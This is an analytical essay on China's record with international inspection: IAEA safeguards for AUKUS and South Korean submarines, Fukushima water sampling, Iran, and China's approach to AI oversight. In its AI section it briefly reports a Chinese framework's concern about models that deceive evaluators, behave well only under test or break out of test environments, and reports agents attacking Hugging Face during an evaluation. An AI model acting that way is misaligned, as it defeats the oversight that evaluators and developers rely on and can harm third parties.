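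China has a reasonable complaint about a change to the IAEA's glossary. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025) reproduces the summary of a workshop China held in Vienna in April 2025, where some participants pointed out that the agency had changed the glossary in 2022. An earlier edition said that the Board would receive any Article 14 arrangement for "prior approval", and the new one said only that the agency would report it to the Board. The glossary has no legal force, but the change made the Board's role look smaller just as the first real case of this kind was approaching.

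According to the same summary, some participants feared that the special committee China proposes would become politicised. Noah Mayhew of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, who spoke at the workshop, makes a similar argument in *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards*. He compares the idea with Committee 25, an earlier Board committee on safeguards that ended in 2007 without agreed recommendations, and expects the same kinds of problems. Other workshop participants suggested checking submarine fuel with information barriers, devices designed to confirm a warhead without revealing its design.

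China has kept AUKUS on the IAEA Board's agenda but has not obtained the committee it wanted. The UK government's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) says the item "has never enjoyed consensus", but China says the Board adopted it by consensus in 2021. Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating in September 2026. AUKUS cooperation has continued, and British and American submarines are due to begin rotating through Australia in 2027.

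### The South Korean submarines

A second case, South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, shows how much of China's objection depends on weapons-grade fuel. The United States approved the plan in November 2025. South Korea intends to make the fuel itself from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which is too low for a practical bomb. It held its first technical talks with the IAEA on 8 October 2026.

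In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded mildly, asking the two governments to be prudent and manage the safeguards issues properly. By November China's position was close to the one it takes on AUKUS. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The State Department answered that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate.

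China can fairly claim some consistency, because its 2021 complaint was partly about transferring nuclear material between countries for military use, and South Korea would also import its uranium. But South Korea's fuel would be far less dangerous than weapons-grade fuel, and China's procedural demand hardly changed. An editorial in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) accused China of a double standard for ignoring North Korea's nuclear submarine. North Korea says it has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits no inspectors, so Article 14 is irrelevant to it, and China can argue that the IAEA has nothing to negotiate there. That doesn't explain why China's April report criticises the safeguards risks of the American allies' submarines but omits the North Korean one.

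### Sampling the water at Fukushima

The Fukushima case concerns safety rather than weapons. Water becomes radioactive as it cools the melted fuel in the reactors that failed in 2011. The operator, TEPCO, filters out most of the radioactive substances. It can't remove tritium, a form of hydrogen, so it dilutes the water with seawater until the tritium is below 1,500 becquerels per litre, a fortieth of Japan's legal limit. Japan began releasing the water on 24 August 2023 and expects to continue for about thirty years.

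Japan asked the IAEA to review its plan to release treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea. After a two-year review, the IAEA found in July 2023 that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. China rejected this finding as a basis for the release and banned all Japanese seafood on the day the release began.

China made several objections to the review. Japan had decided on the release before the agency started its review, so the agency never compared it with alternatives such as evaporation or longer storage. TEPCO had collected the agency's early samples. China also questioned whether the filters would work reliably for decades, and said that the report didn't fully reflect the views of the experts consulted, who included a Chinese scientist.

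The first objection was accurate, though it doesn't show that the release is unsafe. The second was a sound point about method, since whoever takes a sample can choose what goes into it. The IAEA had reduced that risk by having laboratories in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States analyse samples independently. Chinese scientists also joined one of its sampling trips off Fukushima in October 2023, but their government still wanted a broader arrangement.

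Japan and China announced an agreement on 20 September 2024 over the release of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The IAEA would extend its monitoring to the key stages of the release, and China and other interested countries could take samples and analyse them in their own laboratories. In return, China would gradually resume imports of Japanese seafood that met its standards. On 15 October, scientists from China, South Korea and Switzerland took seawater samples near the plant under IAEA supervision. China's atomic energy authority reported in January 2025 that it had found no abnormal levels of tritium, caesium or strontium. A second round of sampling at sea followed in February, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, took part.

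The results led China to reopen its market in June 2025 to seafood from all but ten Japanese prefectures. Its customs agency said monitoring had continued to find no abnormalities. The first shipment arrived that November. Within weeks China halted the trade again, shortly after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, angered it by suggesting that an attack on Taiwan could draw in Japan's armed forces. Chinese officials said Japan had not supplied promised technical documents. Their spokeswoman also said that, after Takaichi's remarks, Japanese seafood would find no market in China.

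China's demand for its own samples was reasonable, and China accepted the results when they were reassuring. The second halt was not based on any new measurement, which means that a government that admits Chinese inspectors can't count on their findings to end a dispute. The demand is also hard to reconcile with China's conduct in the COVID-19 inquiry, when no outsider took part in testing the samples from Wuhan's blood bank.

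### Votes against pressing Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed its enrichment sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 the Board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium, and China voted against that too. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* presents the June finding as the precursor to the Board's later referral of Iran to the UN Security Council.

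The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026. In June, China, Russia and Niger voted against another resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and ten developing countries abstained, according to Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue*. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with the same three countries opposed and eight abstaining.

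Li Song gave China's reasons on both occasions. China regards the American and Israeli bombing of sites under safeguards as the root cause of the breakdown in inspection. He pointed out that the first attack came right after the Board's resolution of June 2025, and said more resolutions would only aggravate the dispute. Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* quotes him urging governments to build on the memorandum the United States and Iran had signed that June.

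The timing is suggestive, but Israel had prepared its attack for months, so the resolution probably didn't cause it. The bombing also doesn't fully explain the loss of access, since Iran had already stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022. China's argument about incentives is more persuasive. A government that expects a critical inspection report to bring bombs or sanctions has a reason to keep inspectors out. According to the Iranian outlet ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), Iran also fears that its enemies will use inspectors' information to choose targets.

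China has used the same reasoning against sanctions. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restored earlier UN sanctions. China called this legally flawed and blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. China and Russia now say the Security Council has finished with the issue. They voted against holding a meeting on Iran after the September referral but lost by 11 votes to 2, the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) reported. They couldn't veto the meeting because the vote was procedural.

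In a joint statement on 18 November 2026, China, Russia and Iran said that full IAEA inspection of Iran could resume only after the attacks and threats against Iran ended and it had credible assurances that neither would recur. They noted that Iran had authorised all the inspections scheduled that year at its Bushehr power station. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), from Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster linked to Hezbollah, reports the statement.

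Western governments replied that the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and cited Grossi's statement that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. The agency's last figure before the bombing was about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. China is therefore asking the world to tolerate a large gap in knowledge about Iran's uranium while objecting to a possible future gap in knowledge about Australia's. Its condition could also delay inspection indefinitely, because nobody can guarantee that a threat will never return.

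### One principle or several interests?

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that safeguards must be impartial and objective, and that governments should reject double standards and settle proliferation disputes through diplomacy. It accuses the United States of applying double standards. In 2021 China's delegate asked why Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent while Australia would receive tonnes of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The comparison has some merit because the treaty sets no enrichment limit for either country. But Iran agreed to its limit in the 2015 deal, after years of enrichment and a record of secret nuclear work, and Australia has no enrichment plant.

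The ministry also cites China's conduct at home. By April 2026 China had put 30 nuclear facilities on the list from which the IAEA may choose sites to inspect, up from nine in 2004, though in 2022 the agency had selected only two Chinese plants. China also says it supports the agency's monitoring in Iran and has contributed 18.1 million yuan to that work.

China has been most consistent about procedure. It wants all interested governments to take part and to decide by consensus, and it asked for this on both AUKUS and the chemical weapons investigators in Syria. Consensus also gives China a veto in bodies where it usually loses votes. China did not always insist on it. In February 2006 it voted for the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, although Cuba, Syria and Venezuela were opposed. Since then the United States has left the 2015 deal and bombed Iran, and China's rivalry with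 Washington has deepened. Either change could explain why China voted differently in 2026.

China tends to want stricter checks when they serve its interests. It wants strict checks on Australia's submarines, which could operate against the Chinese navy, and looser ones on Iran, a partner that sells it oil. More generally, Meier and Staack write that China benefits from strong non-proliferation rules but sometimes treats countries that break them as useful allies against the United States. At the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China attacked AUKUS while resisting a halt to making nuclear material for weapons. Until the last days, it also resisted language on openness about its own arsenal.

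None of this makes China's arguments wrong. Rauf and other specialists share its worry about submarine fuel, and countries with no stake in AUKUS would benefit from a clear rule. Brazil will be a better test of China's motives, because it is a friend of China and is also negotiating an Article 14 arrangement, for a submarine whose fuel it would enrich itself. China's agenda item names only AUKUS, although the committee China proposes would cover every country without nuclear weapons. If China demands the same committee and the same consensus when Brazil's arrangement reaches the Board, its case against Australia will look much more principled.

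## What explains China's choices, and do the other nuclear powers choose differently?

Chinese officials present their demands on Australia, Japan and Iran as one set of principles, which they have described in similar terms for more than thirty years. China's conduct under inspection agreements has varied much more. Scholars and officials have explained it by military weakness, a secretive political system, material incentives, concern for international standing, and distrust of the United States. Material incentives best explain when China makes concessions, and the vulnerability of a small nuclear force best explains what it has never opened to inspectors. Several of its choices need no explanation specific to China, because other nuclear powers, above all the United States, make them too.

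### What China says about verification

China's State Council Information Office set out the country's current doctrine in a white paper of November 2025. China wants rules that treat countries alike, advance in steps acceptable to all parties, and come from the United Nations rather than smaller groups. It supports verification most clearly where a treaty would bind everyone. It wants a legally binding protocol on biological weapons with "an effective verification mechanism", and it supports a treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs as long as the treaty is "multilateral, nondiscriminatory, and internationally verifiable".

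China insists that only the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva may negotiate the second treaty and that all the key countries must take part. The conference decides by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked these talks most of the time since 2009. China can therefore support inspecting plutonium plants without expecting this to happen soon.

On nuclear arsenals, China wants openness to be voluntary and mainly about intentions, and it expects the two largest nuclear powers to make verified cuts first, as the dispute over three-way limits showed.

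China's own treaty drafts show the same preference. In 1994 it sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty in which each would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. No inspector could check a promise about future behaviour, so the treaty would have relied more on trust than on measurement. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a ban on placing weapons in space, which they revised in 2014, but left verification to a possible later protocol. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016), a collection of essays mostly by Chinese specialists, explains that China sees limits on the use of nuclear weapons as the best first step towards abolishing them.

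The white paper contains neither a demand for protection against abusive inspections nor a claim that transparency harms the weaker side more, though people often attribute both to the doctrine. Its warnings about "abusing" security concepts are about export controls. China made the demand about inspections in the chemical weapons and test-ban talks and in the declaration it attached to its signature of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chinese scholars make the claim about transparency, and older official statements come close to it.

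Wu Riqiang, a political scientist and former missile designer, traces China's statements on nuclear transparency in his chapter of the 2016 collection. In a 1991 paper for the UN Disarmament Commission, China argued that openness should not reduce any country's security. Two years later Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's legislature, told a conference in New Delhi that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose theirs first and that nobody should demand a uniform standard. China repeated many of these arguments in Geneva in 2008 and 2009. The Diplomat's *From Washington to Beijing a Nuclear Tit for Tat* (2025) reports that China still argues that its much smaller arsenal justifies less transparency.

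China thus asks for the same rules for everyone, but also for weaker countries to reveal less. These demands are compatible under a complete ban, where every member gives up the same weapon and the same inspection burdens each of them about equally. They can conflict when countries keep very unequal numbers of weapons, because an identical inspection can do more harm to the country with fewer. This would explain why China accepted inspectors under the chemical convention but refuses to let anyone count its warheads. It doesn't explain why China has held back from inspections under the test ban, which would also apply to everyone equally.

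### Ten cases side by side

The table sets out who controlled the inspections in ten cases.

| Regime | Who chose the sites | Who could trigger an inspection | Equal terms? | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA, from China's list | IAEA, until China withdraws the plant | No, they favour China | Admits inspectors; two plants in 2022 |
| Additional Protocol | No visits | Nobody | No, they favour China | Reports trade and cooperation |
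| Test ban | Requesting state | Any member, with 30 of 51 votes | Yes | Signed, not ratified |
| Chemical, routine | OPCW, from compulsory declarations | OPCW | Yes | More than 726 inspections, including those of abandoned Japanese weapons |
| Chemical, challenge | Requesting state | Any member, unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it | Yes | Accepted on paper, never tested |
| Biological draft, 2001 | Inspectorate for visits, accuser for investigations | Inspectorate for visits, a member state for investigations | Yes | Objected to main provisions |
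| COVID-19 inquiry | China and the WHO together | Nobody, without China's consent | No, only China hosted | One visit, second phase refused |
| Border agreements | Inspecting side | Either side, within a yearly quota | Yes | Took part regularly |
| American end-use checks | United States | United States, with Chinese officials arranging visits | No access in return | Delayed until penalties loomed |
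| American audit inspections | United States | United States | No access in return | Refused for over a decade, then accepted |

China does not insist on choosing which sites are inspected. It gave up that control, on equal terms with the other parties, in the Chemical Weapons Convention and on its northern borders.

Equal terms were not enough for the test ban or the biological protocol. Either could have let foreigners into places that mattered greatly to the Chinese armed forces, such as the Lop Nur test site or a biodefence laboratory. Challenge inspections are an exception, because China accepted them even though they cover military sites of every kind. Perhaps Chinese leaders thought managed access would protect those sites, or expected that nobody would ever request an inspection.

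Ten cases can't cleanly separate five explanations, because military importance, secrecy and the lack of any reward tend to occur together, and scholars already knew the outcomes when they proposed their explanations. The most useful cases are the few in which the explanations imply different outcomes.

### Weakness or secrecy

Chinese scholars usually attribute their country's caution to military weakness. Teng Jianqun, whom Wu quotes, argues that strong and weak countries cannot be "measured according to the same standard of transparency". In this view, showing its weapons helps a strong country intimidate others but only exposes a weak country's gaps. Li Bin, the physicist who co-edited the collection, writes that American analysts look for enemies with the ability and intent to do harm, whereas the Chinese worry about dangerous situations, especially falling behind in technology. A government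 with that worry would see an inspection as a way for rivals to learn how far behind it is.

Simple arithmetic shows why a small arsenal is more sensitive to disclosure:

warheads that survive an attack = total × (1 − share destroyed)

Suppose one country has 200 warheads, another has 2,000, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of either arsenal. The first would keep 40 and the second 400. If disclosing the weapons' locations raised the share destroyed to 95 per cent, the first would keep 10 and the second 100. Both would have lost three quarters of their surviving force, but missile defences might stop 10 warheads and could hardly stop 100. Declaring a total without locations would do less damage, though an attacker would then know roughly how many weapons it still had to find.

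This argument fits both China's refusal to open its nuclear forces and the border agreements, which left most of its missiles outside the inspection zone. But if weakness were the main cause, China should have become more open as it grew stronger. Outside estimates put its arsenal at roughly 260 warheads in 2016 and about 600 now. Over that period it stopped declaring its civilian plutonium and suspended nuclear talks with the United States. According to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, the Pentagon sees "no appetite" in Beijing for arms-control talks. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes Christopher Yeaw of the State Department complaining that China has given no indication of where its build-up will end.

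Defenders of the argument can reply that China's arsenal is still far smaller than the American one and that China may yet become more open. But the argument is hard to disprove until someone says how many warheads would be enough.

Foreign critics more often blame a political system that treats information as secret by default. Wu doesn't make this his main explanation, but he gives good evidence for it. In 2014 an environmental monitoring office in Shaanxi province mentioned the DF-41, an unannounced long-range missile, in a routine work report on its website. The page soon became inaccessible. In January 2011 the J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight in front of reporters, hours before the American defence secretary met President Hu Jintao. A defence ministry official still spoke only of "what the media has called a J-20 aircraft". Wu thinks officials may prefer leaks because formal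 declassification is complicated and could cause diplomatic trouble.

Secrecy of this kind does not decide everything, since China has accepted chemical inspections, including visits by foreign inspectors to a small laboratory belonging to the Chinese military. A narrower explanation fits the record better, which is that Chinese officials accept visits they can prepare for but resist handing over raw records they have not reviewed. China's handling of the Wuhan patient data and the auditors' working papers fits this explanation. Unlike military weakness, it also accounts for secrecy about matters with no military importance, such as the animals on sale in a market.

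### Rewards, reputation and trust

In the same collection, Fan Jishe of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says national interests explain China's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Until 1978, he argues, security interests dominated, and China's main concern was whether it could build its own weapons. Economic interests dominated from 1979 to 2002. China first made money from nuclear exports and later restricted them, partly to protect its wider economic interests. Since 2003 it has balanced several interests. His explanation is a useful check on the accounts of American officials, which supply most of the evidence about the 1980s and 1990s.

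Fan also allows that ideology mattered in the early years. China supported Soviet disarmament proposals in the 1950s, then broke with Moscow and condemned the 1963 partial test ban as a way to restrict other socialist countries. The evidence that incentives explain China's choices is therefore strongest for the decades when its leaders put growth first.

If incentives matter most, China should accept inspection when someone offers a specific gain or threatens a specific loss. The reactor negotiations, the end-use checks and the audit agreement fit this pattern. So does the Chemical Weapons Convention, though its commercial side was less obvious. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so a government with a large chemical industry had good reason to join by then.

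Material rewards explain the test ban poorly. China received none for signing, and signing froze its testing programme far behind the American one. In his 2008 book *Social States*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used this case to argue that reputation can influence China without material rewards. In his account, Chinese diplomats wanted other governments to regard their country as a responsible power and disliked being blamed for blocking a treaty that most of the world wanted. Johnston does not claim that their beliefs about security had changed. His 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation* found that China's arms-control policy in the 1980s and 1990s reflected mostly a change of tactics.

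If Johnston is right, China should give way when it is isolated among countries whose opinion it values, particularly developing countries, and hold out when others side with it. It dropped its demand for peaceful nuclear explosions when almost everyone opposed it, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it was about to become the only recognised nuclear power outside. Its votes against the chemical investigators in Syria also fit this pattern, because 23 other countries voted with it in 2018. Reputation probably also helps explain why China signs treaties more readily than it opens sites to inspectors, since other governments notice a signature at once.

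Recent evidence is less favourable to Johnston. China stopped publishing its plutonium figures while other participants in the scheme continued, and it rejected the WHO's second phase despite wide criticism. It may care less about approval than it did in 1996, or it may seek a different kind of standing. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes a government that presents itself as shaping the rules and accepts transparency selectively, on its own terms.

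Another explanation is China's political relationship with the United States. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment reported in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilise that relationship before taking up nuclear issues. Many of the scholars Wu surveys agree. Zhou Bo, for example, argues that transparency can only result from trust. In 2009 a Chinese general, Qian Lihua, said that American arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance flights near China had damaged the trust that openness depends on.

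The Americans and Soviets used inspection in nearly the opposite way, counting each other's missiles because they did not trust each other. The disagreement is about whether intentions or weapons matter more. Chinese scholars point out that British warheads don't worry the United States, because the two are allies. Western analysts answer that a government can change its intentions quickly but needs years to build an arsenal. Inspectors can count weapons but can't observe intentions, so anyone who thinks intentions matter more will expect less from inspection.

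The border agreements support the idea that trust comes first, since China exchanged inspectors with Russia but not with India, with which it still disputes the border. China's suspension of nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024 also fits. The audit agreement does not fit, because China signed it about three weeks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China had responded to her visit by cancelling several military meetings with the United States and suspending talks on climate change. The threat to Chinese companies' American listings mattered more than the bad relations. China seems to require political trust before it grants military access, but not commercial access.

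### Choices that the nuclear powers share

All five nuclear-weapon states decide what their civilian inspections cover. Their voluntary offers to accept inspection took effect in 1978 for Britain, 1980 for the United States, 1981 for France, 1985 for the Soviet Union and 1989 for China. The American and British offers are broader in principle, covering civilian plants except where national security is at stake. France, Russia and China offer only what they choose to list. All five kept the ability to withdraw plants or material from inspection.

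The other nuclear powers also have few plants under inspection, so China's two are not unusual. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, counted two American sites under safeguards and none in Russia. However, one of the American sites was a store of weapons plutonium at Savannah River in South Carolina, whereas China has never put material from its weapons programme under safeguards.

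The five nuclear-weapon states also resisted the Additional Protocol together at first. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, in October 1996 the five wanted its title to refer only to the full safeguards agreements that other countries sign, which would have implied that the protocol did not apply to the five. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA's Board could have agreed on the protocol if the five had not promised to accept parts of it. The United States, Britain and France were the first to change position, supporting the Belgian proposal that China opposed.

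Each country then made an exception for itself. The United States adopted the whole model text but added a national security exclusion, which lets it refuse access to any activity, place or information of direct national security significance without justifying the refusal to the IAEA or other governments. The exclusion covers everything under the Department of Defense. Uribe and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, acknowledge that the United States could in theory use it to block complementary access entirely. But the country declared several research institutions, including national laboratories, and spent years preparing them for visits. Its protocol took effect only in January 2009, more than a decade after the Board approved the model. Russia's protocol has a wider exclusion, which covers the "national interest" as well as security.

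American law also limits chemical inspections. The 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president deny any inspection request if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, although the OPCW relies on laboratories in different countries so that no government has to be trusted to test its own evidence. If the owner of an American site refuses entry, officials normally need a court warrant.

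China and the United States have both signed the nuclear test-ban treaty but not ratified it. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed two thirds in favour, whereas China's legislature has never voted on the treaty. Opponents in the Senate argued that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own warheads.

The United States also resisted biological weapons inspection more than China did. China criticised parts of the 2001 draft protocol, but the United States rejected the draft and any further negotiation on it.

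These American choices weaken the explanations that China acts as it does because it is militarily weaker or because one party rules it. The United States is the strongest military power and has a comparatively open political system, yet it also keeps inspectors out of places it considers sensitive and reserves the final decision for itself. The extent of the area China closes to inspectors still needs explaining.

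### Where China stands apart

The clearest difference is over inspectors' visits, known as complementary access. Britain and France, much like China, limit what they report under their Additional Protocols to work involving countries without nuclear weapons, but they allow complementary access with some exceptions. France rules out wide-area environmental sampling, and Britain allows it only where it would help detect undeclared work in a country without nuclear weapons. Of the five, only China and Russia allow no complementary access. Uribe and colleagues concluded that the two countries' protocols were more valuable as a gesture than as a source of information, since their trading partners often have to report the same transfers.

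France has also accepted inspections that it can't easily end. As a member of Euratom, the European nuclear community, it must open its civilian nuclear industry to European Commission inspectors, though not the material it uses for defence. Britain had the same obligation until it left Euratom in 2020. No comparable outside authority oversees China's reactors and reprocessing plants. American reactor operators also answer mainly to their national regulator.

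China is more secretive than the others about bomb material and warhead numbers. The other four have all announced that they stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and China has made no such announcement. France invited foreign diplomats and experts to see the plants it was dismantling. The United States, Britain and France have all at some point published the size of their arsenals or an upper limit, while China has never published a number. The gap narrowed a little in 2021, when Britain said it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile.

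American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear forces for most of the period from 1988 to 2020, and carried out 328 inspections under New START alone. China has never accepted such inspections, but neither have Britain and France for their own weapons. All three have argued that the two largest arsenals must shrink first. Refusing to join the United States and Russia in limiting weapons is therefore typical of a smaller nuclear power, but China is unusual in also keeping the size of its arsenal secret. Britain has hosted inspections of American weapons, since Soviet inspectors visited the American missile base at Greenham Common under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

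On chemical weapons the comparison favours China, which has no known equivalent of the American act that permits the government to refuse a challenge inspection. But the Chinese government would hardly need such a law, since no Chinese court could order the leadership to let inspectors in.

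## What has China said and done about AI inspection so far?

China has neither offered to let foreigners inspect its AI developers nor ruled it out. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services that companies offer to the public, but no outsider has a similar right. In 2025 China reacted angrily to the idea that American chips might report their location. In 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither would let one side check what the other tells it.

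### What Chinese officials have said

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and many later Chinese statements on AI repeat parts of it. In it, China supported checks on AI in general terms, calling on developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and on governments to promote testing based on a system's risk. It did not specify who would do the reviewing. China also claimed an equal right for every country to develop AI, opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international AI institution. It could cite these passages to support inspection by a UN body or to oppose inspection led by the United States.

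Two weeks later, at Britain's AI safety summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of the most advanced models. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not in that group, but this is weak evidence of reluctance, because nearly all the governments in it were American allies and China may not have had the chance to join.

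Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders that November, when it was still only a proposal. Chinese officials have said its purpose is to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI, and they have not suggested that it should have inspectors. In an action plan published alongside the proposal, China called for a system to test AI risks, shared information about threats and an emergency response, all of which a state could do without admitting foreigners to its laboratories.

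China's November 2025 white paper on arms control treats AI mainly as a military subject. In it, China asks governments to be prudent about military AI and to keep weapons under human control. China also demands an effective verification mechanism for biological weapons, but makes no similar demand in the passage on AI.

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for testing throughout an AI system's life so that people could stop it at a critical moment. China also supported the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in August 2025, which summarises research and cannot visit laboratories. The United States has been much more hostile to this kind of body, and a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected international control of AI. China can therefore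 support UN oversight of AI at little risk to its own laboratories, much as it has called for a biological weapons protocol since 2001.

Chinese officials most often say that people must keep control of AI. Like China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, this is a promise about conduct, so outsiders could not confirm it by counting chips. They would need to see how a developer tests its models and who can shut them down. China has not said whether it would allow that kind of access, but this isn't a refusal, since governments rarely announce a concession before anyone asks for it.

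### What regulators can inspect at home

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content. The rules apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that train a model only for their own research.

A company that wants to release a chatbot in China must use lawfully obtained training data and assess the service's security before launch. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published instructions for this assessment. Reviewers had to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent of them had to be acceptable. They also had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of its answers had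 to be acceptable. A national standard that takes a similar approach followed in November 2025.

If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also file the assessment and details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can also inspect the company after launch. The company must then explain the source and amount of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and give the inspectors technical help.

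These are stronger powers than most governments have over AI developers, but officials use them to look for different things than a foreign inspector would. The first of the five risk categories in TC260's instructions is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass all these tests and still be able to help a hacker break into a power grid.

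The regulator also cannot simply pass on what it learns. The Interim Measures require officials to keep confidential any state and commercial secrets they come across during an inspection. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The government could make exceptions by treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Chinese companies already report to their own government, which then makes declarations to the OPCW. AI filings could work the same way, but they would leave out every model that a company or the army keeps for its own use.

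### What Framework 3.0 asks of developers

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared in September 2024 and is now in its third version. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that version 3.0 lists three dangers also discussed in the West: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. A model that can recognise a test may behave well until its release, so a check just before launch could miss the problem. TC260 therefore asks developers to validate safety during training.

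The framework gives outside evaluators no right of access, partly because it is guidance. Companies can legally ignore it, and TC260 can't give an evaluator a legal right to enter a laboratory. The binding rules that might grant access apply mainly when a company serves the public, and they give inspection powers to state officials. Poe Zhao contrasts this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. They would have roughly the same access as an employee throughout training, with extra checks once a model showed certain dangerous abilities. American law does not require this either.

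The difference matters for accidents that happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation. If a Chinese company's agents did the same during a private test of a model it had never offered to the public, China's rules on public AI services might not apply.

The Chinese rules are also weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Poe Zhao points out that releasing those files may not clearly count as providing a service. But foreigners can test such models without China's permission. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such tests can show what a published model can do, but not how the company trained it or what it has kept private.

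On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about calls to slow AI development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman answered that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Poe Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing that takes no position on any particular mechanism. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators in an essay that also called for stopping chip sales to China, which gave Beijing a reason to distrust his proposals.

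### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China has reacted most sharply to monitoring that a rival might build into hardware. The American company Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be sold in China within American export limits. The United States blocked sales in April 2025 but said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the chip and submit documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

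The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, would have required exporters to add a way of verifying where a chip is. It did not require a remote shut-off. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

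greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replied in 4 milliseconds would be within 600 kilometres of the server. The reply time would reveal roughly where the chip was and nothing about what it was computing.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no "kill switches" and should not have any. An article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof. The Cyberspace Administration has published no evidence of a back door in the H20. According to news reports that August, Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

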